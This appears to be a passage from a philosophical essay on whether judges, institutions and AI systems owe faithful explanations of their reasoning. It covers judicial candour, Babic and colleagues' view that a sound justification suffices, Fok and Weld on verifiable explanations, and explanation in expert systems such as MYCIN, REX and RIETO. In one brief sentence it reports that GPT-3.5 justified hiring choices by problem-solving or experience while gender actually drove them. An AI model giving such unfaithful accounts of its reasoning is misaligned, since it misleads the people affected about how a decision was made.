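Schwartzman thinks that practical arguments can't explain why people believe judges shouldn't mislead, so he looks for a duty not to mislead in the nature of the job. Judges settle disputes with the coercive force of the state behind them. They must justify using that force in terms that the people subject to it can in principle understand and accept, because those people can respond to reasons and a judge who ignores this fails to respect them. People can't assess reasons that a judge keeps to herself, so she has to make her justification public. Schwartzman argues that she also has to believe it. Under his full principle, adjudication is legitimate only if the judge believes that her reason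 is sufficient to justify the decision, discloses it to the people the decision governs, and asserts only reasons that she believes are sufficient.

The requirement that people believe the reasons they give is the hardest part to defend. The legal philosopher Martin Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge didn't sincerely hold the reasons she gave, but irrelevant to whether her decision was justifiable, since that depends on how well she reasoned it. Schwartzman concedes that a judge can give a sufficient reason without believing it. He replies that judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons if they give ones they believe, and that public scrutiny of their actual grounds improves their decisions. Both replies are sensible, but they defend sincerity as a means to better justifications. Omar already has a sufficient justification in either letter, so neither reply applies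 to him.

Schwartzman's principle also doesn't demand the whole derivation. He imagines a judge who believes either of two legal grounds would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers the first, but his two colleagues reject it, so he writes a unanimous opinion based on the second and doesn't mention the first. Schwartzman counts the opinion as sincere and thinks a judge who disclosed everything relevant would be doing more than duty requires. Dana likewise believes the lock is sufficient, so she could satisfy the principle with the labelled letter.

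Fallon reaches a similar conclusion by separating the obligation of candour from the ideal. He argues that judges must believe their own arguments, avoid deliberately misleading readers, and try to show how they could find their reasons adequate. An ideally candid judge would also disclose the moral and policy judgements that moved her, but a judge who withholds even the thinking that decided the case normally breaches no duty. Fallon used to believe that Supreme Court justices who hid such motives were failing in their obligations, but he changed his mind. Hageman, in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning*, also holds that a judge with motives from outside the law owes only a legal justification.

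A duty to be sincere would not guarantee faithful explanations, because a judge can be sincerely mistaken about what moved her. According to Altman's *Beyond Candor* (1990), the legal realists, an American school of critics of formal legal reasoning, complained that judges did not understand their own decisions and urged them to recognise and disclose their motivations. Altman suggests that some ignorance may be useful, since a judge who wrongly believes that the law settles nearly every case may be more restrained. A judge can't have a duty to report reasoning that she is unaware of, although she might have a duty to look for it.

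Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation that extends beyond courts to other institutions that people can't realistically avoid. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C. fired some colleagues of Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, on the basis of a complex proprietary model, and the teachers could find nobody to explain why. On the account of rights she adopts, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and getting mistakes corrected.

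Vredenburgh thinks people usually need to know the relevant rules, the reasons in favour of those rules, and what someone in their position would generally have to do to get a different outcome. She doesn't conclude that they have a right to the decider's motivating reasons. She describes an Australian program that looked for welfare fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work, whose earnings varied from fortnight to fortnight. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case. This required some faithfulness, since the campaigners had to describe the method the program really used. But Vredenburgh wants explanations to be true because false ones are useless or harmful to people who try to act on them.

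This right therefore doesn't help Omar, because he has no further decision to influence and no appeal to make. Vredenburgh could object that the arbitration should have allowed an appeal, since she treats explanations and appeals as parts of one package of rights. But then Omar's complaint would be about the missing appeal, which neither letter would answer. *No right to an explanation* is more sceptical and argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right.

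These arguments for candour and explanation mostly depend on what people can do with the reasons they get. Some reason to value faithfulness does seem to remain, though, if Dana's reasoning was bad. Suppose she never looked at the date either, but ruled against Omar because she disliked his accent and found both good grounds afterwards. The result is still correct and final, but Omar now has a serious complaint. Schwartzman says that people who bring their arguments to a judge can reasonably expect the judge to weigh them, and Dana didn't weigh his. She wronged him by the way she decided, and the labelled letter about the lock would conceal this even though it contained nothing false.

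Dana seems to owe Omar an admission, as people owe an acknowledgement to someone they have wronged even when it is too late to make amends. A sceptic could reply that such admissions matter because they discourage further wrongs, but that doesn't adequately explain why the person wronged wants one. If Dana does owe Omar an admission, she has a duty to disclose her derivation whether or not he can use it. But this duty comes from the wrong she did him, so it doesn't exist in the original case, where she ruled against him because of the date.

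### Good conclusions on bad grounds

The accent case also involves what epistemologists call the basing relation, the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Suppose two jurors hear and understand evidence that proves a defendant's guilt. One believes he is guilty because of the evidence, and the other because he has tattoos. Both jurors have good reasons available for their belief, which philosophers call propositional justification. Only the first has doxastic justification, which means that she holds the belief for those reasons.

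Someone who values faithful explanations could argue from this as follows:

- A reasoner who reaches a conclusion on a bad basis is at fault, even if a good argument for the conclusion exists.
- Finding the good argument afterwards does not change the basis on which she reached it.
- So a person who hears only the good argument has not learned whether the reasoner was at fault.

This argument adds little to the original case. Dana's basis was the late report, which is a good one, so the letter about the lock doesn't hide a fault in her reasoning. The argument matters in the case where her basis was the accent.

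Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to base a belief on a reason. On many accounts, the reason has to cause or sustain the belief. In 1971 Keith Lehrer challenged this with the story of a lawyer who trusts tarot cards, which tell him that his client is innocent of a terrible murder. He goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but valid argument that the client didn't do it. The crime is so upsetting that he couldn't believe this without his faith in the cards. Lehrer held that the lawyer still knows his client is innocent, because he understands the argument. Many philosophers don't share that intuition. If Lehrer is right, a good argument can justify a belief it didn't produce.

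Part of this applies to Dana whoever is right about the lawyer. A belief can gain a new basis over time. Once she has noticed the lock, she can truthfully give it as another reason if someone asks why she now thinks the claim should fail. But nothing she notices after making a decision can be part of what led to it. The same sentence about the lock could therefore be a rationalisation of her ruling and a faithful account of her present opinion.

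The more damaging objection is that the basing relation matters when evaluating a reasoner but creates no duty to report anything. The juror who was swayed by tattoos should have reasoned better, but whether she has to tell the defendant is a separate question, and many countries keep jury deliberations secret. Someone can also reason well and then describe her reasoning badly, but the bad description doesn't make her conclusion any less well founded.

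It is also unclear how much a bad basis matters apart from its effects. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide people there as well as a man who knows it. The obvious reason to care about the basis is that a bad one may fail next time, as the X-ray network's could. Some philosophers hold that knowledge is better than a lucky true belief even when there is no next time. They can say it is better for Dana to have reasoned well, but they value her reasoning, and an explanation only lets other people find out about it.

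### Disclosure and misrepresentation

Of the four arguments, only the honesty argument yields a general duty without relying on usefulness, and that duty forbids misrepresenting the derivation but doesn't require anyone to disclose it. The value of understanding gives Dana a reason, but not a duty, to tell Omar about the date. This fits Fallon's notion of an ideal, since telling him would be to Dana's credit and not telling him would be no serious failing. She would have to disclose her reasoning if it had wronged him, as it did in the accent case. Otherwise, a duty to disclose has to come from a promise, a rule, or something the affected person could do with the information.

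A duty not to misrepresent the derivation still rules out a lot. People who don't know how a result came about would violate it by presenting a guess as the derivation, because that misrepresents what they know. A lender that can't tell how its model reached a decision can list good grounds for the refusal, but it has to add that the model may not have used them. Likewise, to answer honestly about 36 + 59, Claude would have had to admit that it couldn't tell how it got 95. It could then have offered the schoolbook method as a way to check the answer.

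## The view that a sound justification is enough

Dana can honestly give Omar a good reason that played no part in her ruling, as long as she says it played no part. Babic and colleagues think people subject to an opaque AI system's decisions usually need nothing more. On this view, what matters to them is "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation".

### The argument step by step

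The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- To explain a decision, someone has to give the motivating reasons, the ones that actually produced it.
- Post-hoc methods can't supply those reasons for an opaque model.
- People can give normative reasons for a decision, and judge them, without knowing what produced it.
- People can trust a system without understanding how it works.
- So they can trust a model without an explanation if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable.

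A model is justifiable in this sense if the way its use distributes expected benefits and harms has an acceptable ethical justification. Babic and colleagues doubt that a program can choose between competing values, so they want people to supply the justification. They also think that explanations often don't address the ethical question. In one of their examples, a model predicts when a patient will die. A doctor who could explain exactly how the model reached its prediction would still have to decide whether to tell the patient.

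They support the second premise with LIME and a similar program called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs as game theorists would divide a shared bill. They illustrate SHAP's method with a $20 taxi ride. If Alice calls the taxi, she pays $10, and Bob adds $10 by joining her. If Bob calls it, he pays $15, and Alice adds $5. Averaging over the two orders makes Alice's share $7.50 and Bob's $12.50. These shares add up to the fare, but they don't show how the taxi company set it. Similarly, SHAP calculates shares for inputs such as income and debt, but they don't show how the model reached its decision.

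*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* supports the premise with a different argument. An agent with a motivating reason regards something as counting in favour of a decision, and the paper argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to that attitude. But people who ask how a model reached a result may only want to know the steps that produced it, and the model went through those steps whether or not it has motives. Babic and colleagues dismiss attempts to reveal a model's inner workings as misleading, in one sentence that relies on an article from 2023. Lindsey and colleagues have since traced how Claude adds two numbers, although their method doesn't work well for most prompts. The second premise is therefore true of LIME and SHAP but may not stay true of every method. The conclusion could still hold, because the last two premises, if true,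 make an explanation unnecessary even where someone could provide one.

### Tom's place in the kidney queue

To support the third premise, Babic and colleagues imagine a model that ranks patients who need a kidney and puts a man called Tom low in the queue. A justification would compare him with the other patients, and might consider how badly each needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health each would gain. It might also include a rule that race and religion must not count, whatever the consequences. People can discuss all of this without looking inside the model.

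The discussion can also show that a decision is wrong. Suppose the queue contains fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, and fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. The model gives the white patients the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this, and they reach that verdict without knowing how the model works.

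The hospital might reply that it drew lots. Babic and colleagues think that a lottery can justify an unequal outcome in some emergencies, such as a rush to distribute scarce vaccines, though probably not in an ordinary organ queue. But this defence only works if the hospital really did draw lots, which would be hard to believe, since a fair lottery would put all fifty white patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to the process, the outcomes or both. A justification that appeals to the process has to describe it faithfully, so even their view requires some faithfulness.

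### Paracetamol and the red sports car

The fourth premise has good support from medicine. Doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues attribute this trust to clinical trials and to the credibility of the institutions that test and approve drugs. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. A convincing theory, on the other hand, can mislead doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from patients with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false.

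These cases suggest that a good record is a better reason to trust a treatment than a good account of how it works. But researchers can compile such a record only because they can find out whether a patient's pain has gone even if they don't know how the drug works. There is no comparable test of whether Tom deserved to be 57th.

To show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program for allocating organs. It weighs legitimate factors appropriately but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who find this out will trust the program less.

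That is surely correct, but the example also counts against the view it is meant to support. People can discover the rule about cars because the program is transparent. If it were opaque, the hospital could usually tell the driver of a red sports car, truthfully, that someone ahead of him in the queue needed the kidney more or was more likely to survive the operation. The overall pattern would also look normal unless someone thought to compare patients by car. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that understanding a system can be enough to make someone distrust it. This concession matters more than it may seem to, because people want to know when they should distrust a system.

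### What an appeal court reviews

Babic and colleagues find a closer analogy in the American federal courts. An appeals judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact, then asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether his stated reasons are sound. She doesn't try to work out what actually led him to his decision. She may believe that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, but she still reviews the reasons in his opinion. Even he may not know his real reasons, and more than one sound legal argument may support the same decision.

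Judging a ruling by its stated justification works well when the appeals judge can assess the argument herself. Suppose a trial judge had to decide whether "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act includes wetlands. The appeals judge can look at the evidence of what the drafters intended and at whether wetlands usually connect to rivers. The strength of the trial judge's argument doesn't depend on how much he cares about wetlands.

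She is in a different position if he writes that he believed the police officer and not the defendant. She didn't see them testify, and the rules tell her not to substitute her own view of a witness's credibility for his. She has to rely on his judgement, so a bias towards the police could do a lot of damage here without leaving any trace in his reasoning. The analogy therefore supports Babic and colleagues only for reasons that a reviewer can check. (Administrative law does ask which reasons an agency actually considered, according to an article by Sarid and Ben-Zvi that Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* quotes.)

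### Robbins on which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision, not from whoever makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind when she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. He doesn't conclude that children should be able to explain everything they do.

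Robbins thinks the same is true of AI. One program listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. If it misses a case, he reasons, the caller is no worse off than without it, so people should judge it by its accuracy alone. He mentions a worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves. False alarms could also do some harm, but people can count those without knowing how the program works.

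Babic and colleagues present their view as a way of doing what Robbins suggests, but Robbins only partly agrees with them. When a decision does need explaining, such as refusing a loan, he wants the considerations that actually contributed to it. He imagines choosing a chess move because it makes the board look more balanced, when it also happens to be the best move. The move is justified, but because he chose it for an irrelevant reason, nobody should rely on his advice about the next one.

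Robbins concludes that machine learning should stay out of decisions that need explaining. He argues that anyone who checks a program's reasons must already know which reasons are acceptable, and could write them into an ordinary program. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which factors matter without knowing how much weight to give each. For example, a law school might be sure that it should consider only college grades and admission test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This is a good reply to Robbins, but it creates a problem for their own view.

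### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof is the best example of a justification that is enough by itself. If it is valid, it establishes its theorem for anyone who can follow it, whether the author worked it out patiently, dreamed it or plagiarized it.

Readers can still feel that something is missing. The mathematician George Pólya discussed this in his 1949 article *With, or Without, Motivation?*, using a proof of Carleman's inequality. Take positive numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on that add up to a finite total S. For each n, find the geometric mean of the first n numbers, which is the nth root of their product. The theorem says that all these geometric means add up to less than e × S, where e is about 2.718. The proof goes like this:

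1. Choose multipliers c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, such that the product of the first n of them is always (n + 1)ⁿ.
2. The geometric mean of a₁, …, aₙ then equals the geometric mean of a₁c₁, …, aₙcₙ divided by n + 1.
3. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the result of step 2 is at most (a₁c₁ + … + aₙcₙ) / (n(n + 1)).
4. Add up these limits for every n. Each number aₖ appears with the total coefficient cₖ/k, which works out as (1 + 1/k)ᵏ and is always less than e.

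A reader can verify every step and still have no idea why anyone would think of those multipliers. The obvious first attempt is to replace each geometric mean with the ordinary average of the same numbers, but this fails because the averages add up to infinity. The two kinds of mean are close only when the numbers are nearly equal, so it makes sense to multiply the later numbers, which tend to be smaller, by something that grows. Knowing this might help the reader prove other theorems, but it doesn't make the proof more valid.

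The biologist Peter Medawar made a harsher complaint about the natural sciences. In a 1963 talk called *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, he answered that it is, because it misrepresents the thinking behind the research. Papers read as if scientists gather facts without expectations and then draw conclusions, but scientists usually use a hypothesis to decide which facts to look for.

In the sciences, leaving out the history can also hide how weak the evidence is. Suppose a researcher tests twenty false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A paper that reports only the successful test will look more convincing than it should, and readers can't correct for that unless they know about the other nineteen. In mathematics, by contrast, a valid proof is no weaker because nineteen earlier attempts failed.

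### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Many of the proofs also have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI added ten summaries of how the model approached selected problems, so for nearly all the results, a reader gets a justification but no account of how the model reached the result.

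Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, assuming the checking software works and nobody has added an unproved assumption. The check doesn't establish that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. For example, someone might intend a theorem about all networks but write a definition that covers only finite ones. A person has to read the definitions to catch this. Techno-Science adds that Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important.

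The other results depend on human readers for now. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. But a sign error is visible in the text, so an expert can find it without knowing how the model arrived at the proof.

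Until someone has checked a proof, information about its source is still useful. An expert deciding which manuscripts to trust would want to know how often the model's unchecked proofs turn out to be wrong. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. These details also help people judge what the model can do and who deserves credit. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents some earlier results, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness and said separately that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced.

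According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the panel also said that people still need time to understand the new work and fit it into existing mathematics. A formal check can't do that for them, and a complete record of the model's computation probably couldn't either.

### Explanations that help people check an answer

Most decisions don't come with a proof, but an explanation can sometimes make an answer easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide whether to accept an AI system's advice only to the extent that they make the advice easy to check. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to such decisions.

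Suppose a program draws a path through a maze to show that one exists. A person can check whether the path crosses a wall, and it doesn't matter how the program found it. If it does cross a wall, she knows only that this path fails, because there may be another. The explanation would be much less useful if she wanted the shortest route to any of three exits, because a path to one exit wouldn't show whether the other two were closer.

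Even a poor adviser can be useful if its answers can be checked. In another of their examples, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI system only 10%, but the system's explanations always let Avery tell when it is right. Avery accepts the correct answers and classifies the remaining 90% of images alone. The expected score is 10% plus 80% of 90%, or 82%, which is better than either could do alone.

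Fok and Weld looked for this effect in a table of 29 study-and-task combinations from earlier experiments. They recorded whether people with both the system's advice and its explanations did better than either the people or the system alone.

| | Team did better than either alone | Team did not | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation let people check the answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

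In the three unclear cases the team did better, but it also did better when people saw only the system's answer and confidence level, so the explanation may have added nothing.

The pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory perfectly, but it rests on only five successes. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and the tasks differed in other ways too. In four of the successes, people answered questions with the help of written reasons, and the fifth involved mazes. In most of the failures, people were shown which inputs had mattered in tasks such as predicting income or reoffending, and no explanation would let them check a prediction about reoffending on the spot.

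The table also doesn't separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, so it can't show that faithfulness makes no difference. Fok and Weld support that claim by arguing that people often reach an answer by intuition and then work out a careful justification, which can help someone else check the answer even though it isn't how they found it. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model, by contrast, is faithful but too long to use. Fok and Weld limit this claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or learn its strengths over time.

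The later experiment by Palod and colleagues gives the theory some support. Seeing a model's full reasoning didn't help people reject wrong answers to exam problems. The reasoning contained plenty to check, but presumably many participants couldn't follow it well enough to find the mistakes.

### Reasons chosen to fit the decision

A law school may know that grades and test scores both matter but not how to weigh them. If one applicant has better grades and the other a better score, the school can justify admitting either. Babic and colleagues gave the missing weights as a reason to use machine learning, but not knowing the weights also lets people justify opposite decisions. For example, GPT-3.5's explanations referred to problem-solving when it preferred one nurse and experience when it preferred the other, while the candidates' genders influenced its choice.

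Suppose a hospital has forty kidneys and must choose between two patients for each one. One has waited longer, and the other would probably live longer after the transplant. In each pair, one patient comes from a family that has given money to the hospital. The hospital could choose that patient every time, citing waiting time in some cases and life expectancy in the rest. It could send every disappointed patient a letter with a true and relevant reason, without ever disclosing the rule it was following.

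Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can have several justifications and that people can invent false ones, but they answer that requiring a justification at least gives other people something to examine. They also discuss a clinic that treats the sickest patients during a flu outbreak, finds that this leads to a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. Babic and colleagues say that the clinic should disclose the switch and may have to justify it, even though the total numbers may end up balanced. By the same standard, the hospital would have to explain why it kept switching between waiting time and life expectancy.

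This is a good answer if somebody sees all forty letters together. The hospital could do better by committing to a rule in advance, such as always putting the patient who has waited longer first, because it could then no longer pick a reason to fit each decision. But an ordinary program could apply a rule that precise, so, as Robbins argues, the hospital wouldn't need machine learning. If the hospital uses an opaque model because nobody knows the right weights, other people have to study its decisions in bulk, and they will probably miss the donations unless they think to look for them.

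Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves aims such as procedural fairness better than seeing how the algorithm works. They describe procedural fairness as treating relevantly similar cases alike. If each case has only one correct decision, a system that always finds it will presumably do that. In the kidney example, though, either choice is defensible, so the hospital can treat similar patients differently without making a decision that looks incorrect.

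### Justifying the next decision

Robbins's chess player example shows that a justification for one decision doesn't guarantee that the next will be justified. Babic and colleagues can reply that they also require the model to be reliable. A player who wins most of his games is worth listening to even if he can't explain his moves. They can add that people can ask for a justification of a process over time as well as of a single set of outcomes.

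But reliability at one task may not carry over to another. In a well-known case, a neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The network's prediction was therefore reliable for patients who received the usual treatment, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous.

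Regulators handle a similar problem with drugs by approving each one for particular conditions. A hospital could likewise use a model only for the task and kind of patient researchers have tested it on, and repeat the tests when the hospital's practices change. This would prevent many mistakes without anyone having to explain the model. It wouldn't help if people failed to notice a relevant change, such as new X-ray machines that no longer print the word "portable" on their images.

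### The bribed judge

An appeals judge who had evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would look beyond his stated reasons. Babic and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and treat it as an extreme exception, but they don't say why a bribe should matter if the reasons are sound.

Perhaps a trial judge's extreme bias matters because it casts doubt on whatever the appeals judge couldn't check, such as the trial judge's opinion of the witnesses. This would fit fairly well with the view that a sound justification is enough, since the bias would be relevant only as evidence about the quality of the decision. But a milder bias is also evidence, though weaker, so it is hard to limit the exception to extreme cases. Courts have a practical reason to ignore milder biases, because they can't observe a judge's motives and many losing parties would ask them to investigate. That reason is weaker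 for AI models, because an engineer can often change one input, such as an applicant's gender, and run the model again to see whether the result changes.

Alternatively, a judge who takes a bribe may wrong the losing party even if the ruling is correct, just as Dana wronged Omar by ruling against him because of his accent. If so, a sound justification isn't always enough, and the exception is a matter of principle.

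### Who can judge the results

Babic and colleagues' conclusion holds only if people can judge a result, or the pattern of results it belongs to, without knowing its source. Some people can do this better than others. Tom can confirm that the patient above him has waited longer, but he can't tell whether the hospital uses waiting time consistently. A regulator with the records of thousands of transplants can check this. If it publishes its findings, they may give Tom a good reason to accept his place, which the hospital's letter alone couldn't do.

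It may also take time before anyone can check a result, and some results can never be checked. At a bail hearing, nobody can check a prediction that the defendant will be arrested again within two years. After two years, an auditor can compare the model's predictions with what happened, but only for the defendants whom judges released. Nobody will ever know whether the model was right about the defendants who stayed in jail, including those jailed because of a wrong prediction.

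## Explanations rebuilt or simplified for the reader

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Such a program could record every rule it used, so it was easy to produce an explanation that followed its reasoning. But many users found little use for that explanation, and engineers disagreed about whether to make the record more readable or build a new argument for the user.

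### What MYCIN's users could learn

MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections and recommending drugs, worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, tried to establish their conditions, and prompted the doctor for missing facts. At first it could only print an English version of the rule it was working on, which helped its developers find mistakes. They later had it keep a trace of all the rules it used and gave users two commands for exploring the trace (Southwick, 1991, *Explaining reasoning*).

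Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, illustrate how MYCIN explained its questions and conclusions. If MYCIN asked for an organism's morphology (its shape and structure), the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that used the morphology to work out the organism's category. If MYCIN concluded that the organism was pneumococcus, a kind of bacterium, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to that conclusion.

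A doctor could use MYCIN's trace to find a wrong fact about the patient or a rule she disagreed with, but a defendant has no similar help in finding a typing error in his COMPAS form.

The traces didn't explain the rules themselves, however. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason. Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and the hospital has no other suitable drug. Curing the infection would matter much more than avoiding stained teeth, but a trainee who had only the rule wouldn't know that stained teeth were the harm it was meant to prevent.

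The computer scientist William Clancey ran into this problem, which Southwick summarizes as "shallow rules give shallow explanations", when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules. He had reasonably assumed that knowledge good enough for making diagnoses would be good enough for teaching students to make them, but whoever turned the experts' knowledge into rules had left out the experts' reasons for them.

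The traces also left out the strategy behind MYCIN's questions. NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, represented its strategy separately and could therefore explain it. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had been in hospital recently, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history.

The traces also contained too much. Programmers add rules to make a system run faster or to stop it from asking pointless questions, and these appeared in explanations alongside the medical rules. Lacave and Díez add that a long chain of rules rarely reads as a coherent argument. Novices got the same answers as the system's designers. Southwick also reports that WHY and HOW covered at most three of the 13 kinds of question in one researcher's classification. They didn't help a user who wanted to know which of two options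 was better, or why something she expected hadn't happened.

These complaints apply even to faithful traces. A trace could be completely accurate about what MYCIN did and still leave a doctor unable to judge whether that was sensible.

### Wick and Thompson's second problem-solver

Wick and Thompson (1989) concluded that a good explanation often must substantially reorganise the line of reasoning and add information to support the result. They treated explaining as a complex problem in its own right. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argued that existing explanations served the engineers who maintained a system much better than they served its users, because the explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps.

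Their prototype, called REX, left the expert system as it was and went to work after the system had reached its conclusion. Lacave and Díez describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The expert system passes on clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which of these clues the explainer will receive.
3. The explainer searches its own body of knowledge for concepts that justify the clues.
4. Another component turns the result into English.

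The result is a chain of causes that leads from the data to the conclusion. The explainer's knowledge of the subject is separate from the expert system's, so the chain can contain facts the expert system never used. It can also leave out steps the system took. Designers could choose how faithfully REX's explanations followed the expert system's trace.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which the explainer puts together afterwards. He thinks human experts also have two separate lines. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, so they explain it by combining what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of why people explain things so well.

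Suppose a lecturer has to integrate x·cos(x²). She has seen hundreds of similar integrals and suspects that the answer involves sin(x²). She differentiates that, gets 2x·cos(x²), sees that it is twice what she needs, and writes down ½ sin(x²). A student then asks how to do it. She tells him to substitute u for x², so that x·dx becomes ½ du, which leaves half the integral of cos(u), or ½ sin(u). She didn't use substitution herself, but the student can use it on the next problem, whereas "guess, then correct" is useless to someone who can't yet guess well.

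The lecturer isn't deceiving anyone, because the student asked how to do the integral. If he had asked how she did it so fast, the substitution would have been the wrong answer. A researcher who studies expertise would also want to know about the guess.

Rebuilding an argument can also expose a mistake. Wick points out that people often notice something they had missed while explaining a problem to somebody else. He suggests that an expert system that had learned some of its rules from experience could benefit similarly, because an explainer that tried to justify those rules might find exceptions to them.

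### An explanation of a lathe plan

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied Wick and Thompson's approach to manufacturing. A lathe spins a piece of metal while a tool cuts it into shape. A production plan lists the cuts in order, with the tool, speed, feed and depth for each. One plan for making a drive shaft from a cylinder begins with a cut 5 mm deep at 450 metres per minute.

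Kühn and Birk's program, RIETO, receives the problem, the finished plan and a knowledge base compiled from textbooks, old cases and interviews with experts. It doesn't use a record of how the planning program reached its plan, so it can explain a plan made by a person just as easily as one made by a computer.

In a sample session, a user selects the second cut and asks why its insert, the part of the tool that does the cutting, is size 15. RIETO finds an answer in four steps:

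1. It collects every rule that recommends an insert size, including rules that recommend a different size.
2. It discards the rules that don't apply to this job.
3. It keeps the rules whose recommendations agree with the plan.
4. It chooses the rule that fits the case most specifically.

The third step checks each rule against the whole plan. If a rule recommends a speed and a feed together, but the plan uses the recommended speed with a different feed, RIETO won't use that rule to justify the speed, because the rule doesn't support the plan as a whole.

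RIETO answers with the rule that a cut with a medium chip section should have a square insert of size 15. The user then asks why this rule is valid, and RIETO displays the reason stored with it. Finally, she asks for the source and gets the title of a basic textbook on lathes. She never learns whether the planning program used the rule. The planner matches a job to an outline plan and fills in the details, and it may have arrived at size 15 in another way.

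Unlike most of the justifications discussed so far, RIETO's answers can count against the result. If every rule that applies recommends a size other than the one in the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the plan's size and lists those rules. A user can also suggest an alternative and ask why the plan doesn't use it. RIETO then sorts the relevant rules into those that favour the plan, those that favour the alternative and those that fit both. If they all favour the alternative, it reports that the alternative is better.

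### Making the system's own reasoning readable

William Swartout responded to MYCIN's shortcomings by recording more of the reasoning behind a system. The developers of his XPLAIN system supplied two kinds of knowledge instead of writing the rules by hand. One was a model of the subject, such as facts about what causes what. The other was a set of general principles for getting things done, with the facts that make each one applicable. An automatic programmer then wrote the expert system from this knowledge by breaking each goal into smaller ones, and recorded how it did so.

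In a system like this, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children could come from a general principle about avoiding harmful side effects and a fact about the drug's effect on teeth. The finished program might use only the rule when it handles a patient. But the rule exists because of the fact about teeth, so an explanation that cites that fact describes how the system came to behave as it does. Wick and Thompson's explainer could have supplied the same fact, but only as something that happens to support the rule.

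Swartout, Johanna Moore and their colleagues developed this idea into the Explainable Expert System, a framework for building such programs. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, put fidelity first among the requirements. They argue that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. The framework therefore had to produce its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve problems. Moore and Paris ruled out text that programmers wrote in advance, because nobody could guarantee that it would stay accurate as the system changed.

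One example is a program that advises people on their code in Lisp, a programming language. It recommends replacing a command called SETQ with one called SETF. The system has information on many differences between the two, but only one matters for the purpose of the change, which is to make the code easier to maintain. SETQ can assign values only to simple variables, whereas SETF can assign them to "generalized variables". The system has no record that this user knows the term "generalized variable", so it adds a definition.

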